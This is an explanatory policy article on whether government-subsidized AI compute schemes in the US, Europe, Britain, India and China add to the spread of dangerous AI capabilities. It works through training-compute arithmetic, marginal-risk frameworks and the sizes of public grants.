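# Does subsidized and public AI compute spread dangerous capabilities?

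## What is the worry about public AI compute?

Public AI compute is computing power that a government owns, pays for or subsidizes so that others can train and run AI systems, mostly on specialized chips (GPUs). Governments have funded supercomputers for weather forecasting and physics for decades. Many have recently added AI programs, largely because private companies hold most of the chips and university researchers cannot keep up. The United States has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the United Kingdom has its AI Research Resource, and the European Union runs supercomputers through a joint body, EuroHPC. China and India also subsidize access.

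The worry is that public AI compute gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. More compute generally makes AI more capable, and a capable enough model could help someone write malware or work towards a biological weapon. A recipient might build or alter a model for a harmful purpose, or a well-meaning recipient might publish a model that somebody else misuses. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in a footnote to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that wider access for non-profits is laudable, but that without oversight it could carry the same risks as AI development in general. They expect the overwhelming majority of academic and non-profit users to do socially useful work, but they are concerned because poorly supervised funding in other sciences has sometimes paid for unjustifiably risky research.

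Public compute may be too small and too easy to replace to have much effect on the spread of dangerous capabilities. An allocation may be a small fraction of what a leading company spends on one model, and a person who is refused one can rent similar chips or download a strong model that someone else trained. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the top developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so others already have much of it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed the best downloadable model for hacking tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, only six to seven months behind the best closed models.

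In December 2026, a disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer gave the worry some new force. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had mostly guessed higher. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw the figure as bad news for any plan that relies on monitoring the largest clusters, since dangerous training might soon fit on compute that nobody monitors. Another commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Calculating whether a public scheme could supply anything like 10^26 operations requires defining a few terms.

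### Making a model and running it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, a computer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model tries tasks and the developer's system rewards good results. Kaplan says this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and be a helpful and harmless assistant. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this later training.

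Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialized set of data. It adjusts the model's parameters in the same way as the original training but uses a tiny fraction of the compute. Inference is running a finished model. A single answer takes very little compute, but Sastry and colleagues point out that popular models give so many answers that inference uses most of the world's AI compute.

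Some developers publish their models' parameters, which makes the models "open-weight". Anyone can download an open-weight model without paying for the pretraining, fine-tune it (to remove its refusals, for instance), and run it on any suitable machine without a company monitoring its use. Closed models stay on the developer's own servers, and customers use them through an application programming interface (API), where the developer can filter requests and block users.

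### What governments actually provide

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, defines public compute as any initiative that uses government funds to give particular groups access to computing resources. It sorts these initiatives into four types: general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller regional facilities, and public money spent on commercial services. A simpler way to sort them when judging risk is by who runs the chips and who pays.

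In the oldest arrangement, the state owns the cluster, researchers apply for time, and a national laboratory or university runs their jobs. EuroHPC works this way and is free for research projects. Governments can instead offer credits or vouchers that cover part of a user's bill from a commercial cloud company. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024) reported that several Chinese cities were covering 40 to 50% of the cost for AI startups and researchers. A government can also subsidize commercial suppliers so that they rent out chips below the market price. India had set aside about $600 million to subsidize GPU procurement. Many schemes combine these approaches, such as the plan for NAIRR, which joined government supercomputers to commercial clouds behind a single portal.

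The worry differs between vouchers and state-owned clusters. A voucher lowers the price of compute its holder could in principle have bought anyway, and to the cloud company the holder looks much like any other customer. A state-owned cluster can offer thousands of tightly connected chips in one block, which a small group would struggle to rent, but its operators know who the users are and can look at what they run. Sastry and colleagues compare the two on other grounds. They say vouchers are quicker to set up because they need no new institution, but tend to strengthen the largest cloud companies.

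Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and startups mainly need small clusters of GPUs for development work. This is some reason to doubt that public compute spreads dangerous capabilities, though a scheme's largest grants matter more to that question than its typical ones.

### Counting operations

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, set out two ways to estimate it. One starts from the model:

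training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13), or about 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Inference needs only the first step, at 2 operations per parameter per token.

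The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves. It is usually between 20 and 60%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The Nvidia H100, for some years the standard AI chip, peaks near 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilization, one H100 performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.4×10^18 FLOP, in an hour. A million GPU-hours (1,000 chips for six weeks) yield about 1.4×10^24 FLOP.

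With both formulas one can translate between models and grants of chip time:

| Job | FLOP | H100-hours at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Generate 1 million tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model | 1.4×10^17 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tune that model on 100 million tokens | 4.2×10^19 | 29 |
| Pretrain a 3.8-billion-parameter model on 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5×10^22 | 52,000 |
| Pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3×10^24 | 4.4 million |
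| Pretrain Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model of 2024 | 3.8×10^25 | 26 million |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 69 million |

On these numbers, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model takes around 150,000 times less compute than pretraining it. A scheme could therefore offer far too little compute to build a frontier model and still offer far more than anyone needs to modify one.

The estimates are rough but fairly accurate. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found a difference of about 6% between the simple formula and a detailed count. Meta used 16,384 H100s, so 26 million GPU-hours would take 67 days, which is within the two to four months that large runs usually last. Utilization is a bigger source of error. Across the usual range of utilization, the 70-billion-parameter run would need 2.9 to 8.8 million GPU-hours. The European Commission's worked example, reported by the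 trade news site PPC Land, converts 370,000 H100-hours into 6.5×10^23 FLOP, which implies utilization of nearly half of peak speed.

Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token, and only these active parameters count in the formulas. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary 50-billion-parameter model. Chips also run about twice as fast in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one, so a GPU-hour can provide more computation than the table assumes. But chips usually run well below 40% utilization when generating text, so the table's first row is a minimum.

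### The proposal to NAIRR

The first formal statement of this worry to a public compute program seems to have come on June 30, 2022. Congress had ordered a plan for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2020, and in May 2022 the task force in charge published an interim report and invited comments. Heim and Anderljung (2022), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, responded with *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. They approved of the report's protections for sensitive data, which included tiers of access, but objected that it did too little about the risks of the AI systems that people would build with the resource. They proposed tiers for compute as well, with more review for projects that receive more of it.

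Their argument for using compute as the measure had two steps. First, the performance of AI models tends to rise with training compute, and the leading systems of the day (the language models GPT-3 and PaLM, and AlphaFold for protein structures) had all used a lot of it. Second, performance is a fair guide to impact, good or bad, since a more capable system has more uses. Data matters too, but its quality had no agreed measure, and operations are easy to count.

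Heim and Anderljung thought that reviewing projects by their stated purpose alone was insufficient. Researchers had already shown that an AI tool for drug discovery could design toxic substances. With general-purpose models, even the developer may not know in advance what the model will be able to do. They still wanted stricter rules, in addition to the compute tiers, for sensitive fields such as health care and biometric identification.

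At the bottom, a project would describe its plans, sign a code of conduct and accept occasional spot checks. At the top, they suggested that developers follow the risk-management framework that the US standards agency NIST was then writing, go through extended review, and agree to policies on publication and use. Outside auditors or "red teams", who attack a system to find its faults, might test the model. NAIRR could also give a few dozen researchers early access and pay them for flaws they found, or keep the most capable models behind a monitored API.

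As a starting point, they suggested setting the boundaries between tiers at fractions of the compute, measured in FLOP, used in the final training run of state-of-the-art systems. They chose the final run because developers commonly reported it, but admitted that it leaves out earlier experiments and so understates the total compute needed. They also wanted different boundaries for different fields, since the best protein-folding models need far less compute than the best language models.

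The pair gave no percentage, but suppose the top tier began at 1% of a 10^26 FLOP run. That is 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 700,000 H100-hours. A relative boundary helps reviewers focus on a few large projects, but it moves with the frontier and isn't based on danger. The boundary rises as companies train larger models, while better methods keep lowering the compute that any given capability requires. A project could therefore stay under the boundary and build something that would have been at the frontier a few years earlier.

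Fine-tuning is the larger gap. A tier at 700,000 GPU-hours, or even at 700, would never catch a project that spends 29 hours altering a downloaded model. Heim and Anderljung knew that a small budget could do a lot with a finished model. They estimated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had probably needed less than $100 of compute. But they expected companies to become increasingly reluctant to let others download their models, so they recommended that NAIRR offer access through an API with safeguards against misuse. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models*, by Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, argues for this at greater length. The prediction was right about many of the strongest American models. The gap is serious because open-weight models are only months behind those models, which Heim and Anderljung did not foresee.

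In August 2022, Heim and Anderljung sent the same idea to the British government, which was reviewing its computing needs. Their submission, *Future of Compute Review* (2022), recommended tiered review if the UK created a compute fund.

NAIRR's designers adopted the form of the proposal but left out most of its purpose. The final plan, the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), includes the principle that "as the size of the request grows larger, the bar for review increases". But the review concerns eligibility, merit and the sharing of a scarce resource. For a starter grant worth about $1,000, staff would check a simple form within two weeks. Quarterly panels of peer reviewers would assess larger requests, which would have to include a research proposal, evidence of funding and an estimate of the computing needed.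 The rules on access and security set no tiers in FLOP, and no amount of compute triggers an audit or a test for dangerous capabilities.

Some of the plan's other provisions could still catch a hazardous project. The NAIRR Task Force wanted yearly training for every user, an ethics board whose remit included AI risks, and a security framework under which staff approve projects and monitor users. It also told the future operator to consider the NIST framework when writing policies for the whole resource, but did not require the biggest projects to follow it. But it made open release the default for research products, whereas Heim and Anderljung had wanted the riskier models kept behind an API.

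NAIRR's designers also meant it to grow, and called for at least one supercomputer able to train models with a trillion parameters. They did not specify the number of training tokens, which greatly affects how much compute such a model would need. If every parameter is active, training on 300 billion tokens would take 1.8×10^24 FLOP, and training on 15 trillion would take 9×10^25, close to the figure that Kaplan gave for most of Anthropic's models in 2026. The scheme has taken years to move beyond a pilot. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation launched an operations center for it. Jamison (2026) reported in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* that UC San Diego and UT Austin will run the center together. Its task is to help more researchers get computing power, according to Kelley (2026) in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI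 research infrastructure*.

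## How can one tell how much risk a subsidy adds?

If a student uses free university GPUs to write malware, the student has misused public compute. But the scheme has added risk only if the student would have been less likely to manage it without the free GPUs. The quantity that matters is marginal risk, meaning the risk that exists with the scheme minus the risk that would exist without it. One way to estimate it is to list everyone who might do harm and add up how much the scheme changes each person's chances:

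marginal risk = Σ (P_with − P_without) × P_misuse × harm

P_with is the probability that an actor gains a dangerous capability within some period, such as a year, if the scheme exists. P_without is the same probability if it doesn't. P_misuse is the chance that the actor then uses the capability to do harm, and the last term is the expected damage, in deaths or dollars, if the actor does. The Σ means adding up the results for all actors.

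An actor adds almost nothing to the sum if the first two probabilities are nearly equal. They are nearly equal for people who can't get access to the scheme and for people who have a good substitute, such as rented chips or a model that someone else has already altered. The same goes for people whose main obstacle isn't compute. For example, somebody who wants to make a poison but lacks laboratory skills gains little from 10,000 GPU-hours.

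Substitutes are often imperfect, though. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists conditions under which one company's risky model makes no difference because another company's is available. Bad actors must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Similar conditions apply to compute. Someone rejected by a public scheme may not know how to rent a cluster, and someone who can already afford some GPU-hours can do more with additional free ones.

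The added risk should be measured in absolute terms. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. This is hard to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends first estimating the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimating what the models add. Williams and colleagues think differences in risk are generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are too rare to provide much data.

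### Misuse, publication and theft

The simplest way a scheme can add risk is for a user to misuse the compute it allocates. Estimating this risk means adding up the risk from only the scheme's own users, and the operator usually knows who they are.

A legitimate user might also train and publish a model that somebody else misuses. The sum then covers everyone in the world who can download the model, whether or not they applied to the scheme. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers can't recall a published model, and found that people had fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

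A published model adds much risk only if it is better at a harmful task than the models people can already download, because otherwise most attackers gain nothing from it. The models have to be compared on that task, since a model can be mediocre overall and excellent at virology. The comparison also has to account for tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by Beijing-based Concordia AI with Z.ai, says developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning.

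A model's size also affects how much risk it adds. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise. A small model that runs on a laptop could therefore add risk even if much larger downloadable models outperform it. Tse and colleagues also warn against considering each type of user separately, because one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result to people who couldn't have done it themselves.

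Finally, an outsider could break into a public cluster and run jobs on it or copy the weights of an unpublished model. Stolen weights pose much the same risk as published ones, so they too matter mainly if the model is better than those already available to download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Stolen computing time matters if the thief couldn't have got as much elsewhere.

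### Does the subsidy cause anything?

Economists call activity "additional" if it would not have happened without the subsidy. Suppose a startup planned to rent 10,000 GPU-hours, and a voucher then pays for half of them. If the startup spends some of the savings on another 2,000 hours, only those 2,000 are additional. It might spend the rest on salaries or data, which could also make its models better, so counting only GPU-hours can miss part of the subsidy's effect.

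Some subsidies only make a project happen sooner, so the added risk lasts only until the project would have happened anyway. Subsidies can also displace other users. When chips are scarce, a government that buys 1,000 of them may leave some private customer with fewer.

Defenders of public compute want to say that subsidies make new research possible, and also that they're harmless because anyone dangerous could get the compute elsewhere. These claims conflict unless the researchers who need the subsidy are different people from those who would misuse it. For example, a grant may decide whether a linguist with no budget can train a model at all, but make no difference to a criminal gang that can pay for its own chips.

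### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a government gives 1,000 students 500 GPU-hours each. It also gives one laboratory 4 million GPU-hours to train a general-purpose model and publish the weights. The dangerous capability is having a model that reliably helps its user break into company networks. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Half of the students could already get such a model by renting chips or downloading one, and the free hours raise that share to 51%. Very few of them would use it to commit a crime. The relevant group for the laboratory's model is 1,000 would-be attackers around the world, who are far more likely than the students to misuse whatever they get.

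| | Student allocations | National model, weaker than existing downloads | National model, stronger than existing downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| P_without | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| P_with | 51% | 5.01% | 7% |
| P_misuse | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Harm per misuse | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm added in a year | $1,000 | $100,000 | $20 million |

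The weaker national model still adds some risk, because a few attackers might have heard of it and not of the better ones. The $20 million figure for the stronger model is too high if another developer would have published an equally capable model soon afterwards. If that would have happened six months later, the scheme is responsible for only half of the year's harm, or $10 million. If there was also a 50% chance that the laboratory would have raised private money for the same project, the figure falls to $5 million.

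The laboratory received eight times as much compute as the students, but in the stronger case it added 20,000 times as much expected harm. Making the students 100 times as likely to misuse the capability would raise their expected harm only to $100,000. The estimate for the laboratory depends mostly on how its model compares with models that can already be downloaded, which changes the result by a factor of 200. The dollar totals have no meaning in themselves, and a capability that could help start a pandemic would need a far larger figure for harm.

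### The framework for open-weight models

Much of the thinking about marginal risk in AI comes from the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for analyzing any particular kind of misuse:

1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is. A lone hacker and a state have very different resources.
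2. **Existing risk.** Work out how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. **Existing defenses.** Describe what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Given the existing risks and defenses, look for evidence that open models make things worse.
5. **Ease of defense.** Consider how defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps with the same models.
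6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion takes for granted, for instance about how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws but considerable for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Attackers had long had automated tools for finding flaws, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models, and defenders could use the same models. People had made such sexual images with Photoshop for years, but open image models let non-experts produce them easily, could run on a phone or laptop, and had guardrails that users could easily circumvent. The researchers found few plausible defenses against these images.

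The first of those judgments shows how quickly such an analysis can go out of date. Tse and colleagues report that by 2026 Z.ai was worried enough about the dual-use risks of GLM-5.3 that it let vetted security partners test the model before it published the weights.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They concluded that none of these six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

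The steps apply fairly easily to public compute. Existing risk is what a given actor can already do with rented chips and downloaded models, and existing defenses include any checks cloud companies make on their customers. Evidence of added risk would be a user, or someone who downloads a user's model, who can do something harmful that they couldn't do before.

### How developers have used the comparison

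AI companies now make similar comparisons when deciding what safeguards a model needs. By October 2025, 13 organizations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the organizations referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI had to judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it had to keep them stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

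Tse and colleagues decide how much scrutiny an open-weight release needs by comparing it with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive testing, with outside audits, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation.

OpenAI also compared models when it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that took 2.1 million H100-hours to train. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close even to a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned for harm. So a very skilled team used about two million GPU-hours without advancing open models much further in this field, though OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data.

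### The rising baseline

OpenAI's baseline changed during the comparison. At first the company compared gpt-oss-120b mainly with a version of DeepSeek's R1. Then two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI added them to the baseline. Once published, gpt-oss-120b became part of the baseline for the next developer.

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that a long series of them, each acceptable because it is only slightly worse than the last, can add up to an unacceptable total. Bengio and colleagues warn of this, and Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic. The bluntest version is *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post from the newsletter The Real AI. It argues that if ten companies each increase the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%, and that a company whose next step looks too risky can simply take smaller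 steps.

A commenter on the post replied that the extra risk from one more developer can be small. Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to build one has a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than 3 percentage points because the disaster was already likely.

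I think this arithmetic supports both sides.

As the commenter says, stopping any one of the three developers would barely help. But if each counts only the risk it adds to the other two, their contributions total less than 9 points of an 89-point risk. The marginal test correctly measures what one developer changes, but it badly understates what all three could change by stopping together.

One alternative is to measure against a fixed date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline of roughly 2023 technology with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body, accepts that a moving baseline can allow "risk creep", but notes that a fixed one could handicap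 careful developers while others continue with weaker safeguards. Another option is an absolute limit, which doesn't loosen when others take more risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

A public compute scheme should be compared with the world without it, because that is what a government can choose. If private companies are driving the total risk up, canceling student allocations won't bring it down. But the comparison should remove the whole scheme, including every model its users have already published. Otherwise a funder could use a model trained on last year's grants to justify this year's. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed what is safe to release, and a funder could do the same for its grants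 as a group. Governments deciding jointly would need to compare the world with all of their schemes to the world with none.

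## How much compute do public schemes hand out, and to whom?

Public grants range from a few GPU-hours for a student's class project to more than 10 million for a national model-building effort. The amount of computation in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs 1.4×10^18 FLOP an hour, the older Nvidia A100 about 4.5×10^17, the AMD chips in several American and European machines about 5.5×10^17, and the Intel chips in Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, perhaps 1.2×10^18.

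Scientific programs often count node-hours instead. A node is one server. Each node has six GPUs on Aurora and four on the other GPU machines with node-hour figures below.

### The United States

NAIRR is the American scheme aimed most directly at AI. Its users must work through an eligible organization based in the US, though non-citizens can use most of the machines. A research project must involve AI, finish within 12 months and share its results openly (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*). Startups and small businesses qualify if they have federal grants, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

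Most NAIRR grants seem to be small. Dahan (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, gives the example of a class of 150 students who each need half an A100 for 20 hours. The NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports that David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a machine in Texas. One request that Michael and Middelkoop present as excellent asks for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on Intel's Gaudi chips, to train models about 200 times with different settings.

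In 2024 the scheme set no upper limit on requests, but its hardware limits what it can grant. Dahan lists 1,360 federally funded chips of the H100's generation, spread over five machines. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts the whole program at roughly 5,000 H100s. That may now be too high, because Summit, the largest machine in an early estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was due to close in October 2024. Private donors add some capacity. The cloud company Voltage Park promised NSF a million H100-hours for the entire program, about as much as Britain offers to a single large project.

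The new operations center won't do much by itself to change this. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the center will get $35 million over five years, which pays for a portal, user support and coordination among the organizations that own the chips. NAIRR has served about 900 research teams and educators since January 2024.

The US Department of Energy hands out far more compute. Its INCITE program awards 60% of the available time on the largest machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge, and any researcher or organization in the world can apply. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) reports that 143 teams asked for a total of 141 million node-hours for 2026, and 75 projects received time. Panels of scientists judge the proposals, and laboratory staff check that the code is ready to run.

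Much of this time goes to physics. One of the larger grants in the Department of Energy's *2026 INCITE Awards* (2026) gives a team studying quarks 2 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Oak Ridge's Frontier. But the awards also give a University of Michigan team 1 million Aurora node-hours, or 6 million GPU-hours, to build foundation models for materials, and a University of Chicago team 550,000 node-hours to design new proteins from written prompts. A second program, ALCC, lets a project request up to 2 million node-hours on either machine, according to the Department of Energy's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*.

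The Michigan grant is 120 times the size of the 50,000-hour NAIRR request. Heim and Anderljung proposed compute tiers to NAIRR, but the Department of Energy gives the largest American grants.

### Europe and Britain

EuroHPC's AI Factories combine supercomputers with support for companies and researchers who want to use AI. They offer companies three sizes of grant, as IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025) sets out:

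- Playground gives new users 5,000 GPU-hours within two working days.
- Fast Lane gives 10,000 to 50,000 within four.
- Large Scale starts at 50,000 and lasts up to a year.

Small companies, including startups, pay nothing, while other industrial users can pay for commercial access, according to LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland. Reviewers check only technical feasibility for the two smaller grant sizes. Experts score innovation and impact only for Large Scale grants, so a company can get 50,000 GPU-hours without anyone scoring what it plans to use them for. That is enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens several hundred times, even on A100s.

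IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing center, put the Large Scale ceiling at 2.4 million GPU-hours. The grant-listing website Granted reproduces a version of the call with a ceiling of 4.6 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. That version also limits use of the machine to 339,000 GPU-hours a month, or 4.1 million a year, equivalent to about 460 chips running nonstop. According to the same version, high demand had closed MareNostrum 5 and LUMI to new grants.

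Academics apply separately, for 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours over six months. The EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* show that eligibility for time on its older machines extends well beyond the EU, to countries including Israel, Tunisia, Türkiye and the UK.

Competitions have produced larger awards. In 2024 four startups, chosen from 94 proposals, shared 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Italy's Leonardo supercomputer. For a contest to train a frontier model, EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the winner up to 2.5% of its total capacity for a year.

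Britain's AI Research Resource has similar tiers. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists up to 10,000 GPU-hours for researchers at any UK organization, up to 20,000 for small and medium-sized ones, and 50,000 to 1.4 million through an open call for AI in science. UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July, offered up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI in Bristol. Applicants review one another's proposals, and a partial lottery helps choose among the strong ones. Companies must also spend their own money, since the compute can make up at most 35 to 70% of a project's cost, depending on the company's size and the type of work.

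The British reviewers consider ethics and look for evidence that a project's progress depends on getting more compute. If they choose well, many recipients couldn't easily have got the compute elsewhere.

### India and China

India and China mostly make compute cheaper instead of giving it away. In 2025 the Indian government said the average subsidized price was about 65 rupees, less than a dollar, per GPU-hour. Startups, researchers and students can apply. The largest award went to Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru. In April 2025 the government promised it 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours, which is more than any of the American or European grants above.

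The value of a Chinese voucher depends on the user's own budget. Suppose a startup has $1 million and GPUs rent for $2 an hour. It can buy 500,000 GPU-hours at full price, or a million if the city pays half. A student with no money gets nothing from the discount. Nagar and Eaves also describe more than 30 city computing centers and a national network meant to sell computing power like a utility, with universities and companies as the main intended users.

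### From a student's grant to a national model

The table converts these grants into FLOP, assuming 40% utilization. In ranges, the low end assumes A100s and the high end H100s. The figures for Aurora are probably too high, because less AI software is available for Intel's chips and developers may struggle to reach 40%.

| Grant | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One student in the NAIRR class | 20, on half a chip | 4.5×10^18 |
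| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 | 2–7×10^21 |
| UK entry-level grant | 10,000 | 1.4×10^22 |
| NAIRR research request | 50,000 | 2–7×10^22 |
| Chinese startup in the example above | 1 million | 1.4×10^24 |
| Largest UK open-call grant | 1.4 million | 2×10^24 |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, at the lower ceiling | 2.4 million | 1–3×10^24 |
| Michigan materials models on Aurora | 6 million | 7×10^24 |
| OpenEuroLLM | over 10 million | 4.5×10^24 to 1.4×10^25 |
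| Largest ALCC request on Aurora | 12 million | 1.4×10^25 |
| Sarvam AI | 18 million | 2.5×10^25 |

The largest grant provides more than 5 million times as much compute as the student's, but only a quarter of what a 10^26 FLOP run uses.

OpenEuroLLM shows how much a headline figure can hide. This European consortium is building open language models for all the official EU languages. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours across four machines: LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER, in Germany. LUMI has AMD chips, Leonardo has A100s, and the other two have chips of the H100's generation. The consortium gave no split between them. If all the hours were on Leonardo, they would yield 4.5×10^24 FLOP, and if all were on JUPITER, 1.4×10^25. An equal split gives:

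2.5 million × (5.5×10^17 + 4.5×10^17 + 1.4×10^18 + 1.4×10^18) ≈ 9.5×10^24 FLOP

This is about a quarter of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But the consortium can't easily put it all into one model, because chips in a training run exchange data constantly and developers usually keep a run on one machine. JUPITER's quarter of the hours would yield only 3.5×10^24 FLOP. OpenEuroLLM also plans to experiment with smaller models before choosing a design for the larger ones. If those experiments used half of JUPITER's share, the rest could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens.

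### The machines behind the grants

The largest public machines used for AI have far more capacity than any of these grants provides. The GH200 in the table pairs an H100-generation GPU with an ordinary processor.

| Machine | Main AI chip | Number of chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Argonne | Intel Max 1550 | 63,744 | Operating |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | AMD MI250X | about 38,000 | Operating |
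| JUPITER, Germany | Nvidia GH200 | about 24,000 | Operating |
| Alps, Switzerland | Nvidia GH200 | about 10,800 | Operating |
| Isambard-AI, UK | Nvidia GH200 | 5,448 | Operating |
| Equinox, Argonne | Nvidia Blackwell | 10,000 | Announced in 2025 for 2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | Nvidia Blackwell | 100,000 | Announced in 2025 |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | No figure at announcement | Announced in 2025 for 2026 |
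| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | No figure at announcement | Announced in 2025 for 2028 |

One user gets only a small share of a public supercomputer's capacity. Running nonstop for a year, JUPITER's chips would provide about 210 million GPU-hours, or 3×10^26 FLOP, which is why such machines may matter for laws that set training-compute thresholds. But IT4Innovations lists a maximum of 220,000 node-hours on JUPITER for a single project, which is 880,000 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of the year's total. The largest grant in Britain's open call is about 3% of a year on Isambard-AI, and the largest ALCC request is about 2% of a year on Aurora.

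These limits are policies that a government can change. UKRI reserves the right to pause ordinary projects on the British machines to make room for urgent national needs. OpenEuroLLM was the first AI project to get its hours through a special "strategic access" arrangement across several EuroHPC centers.

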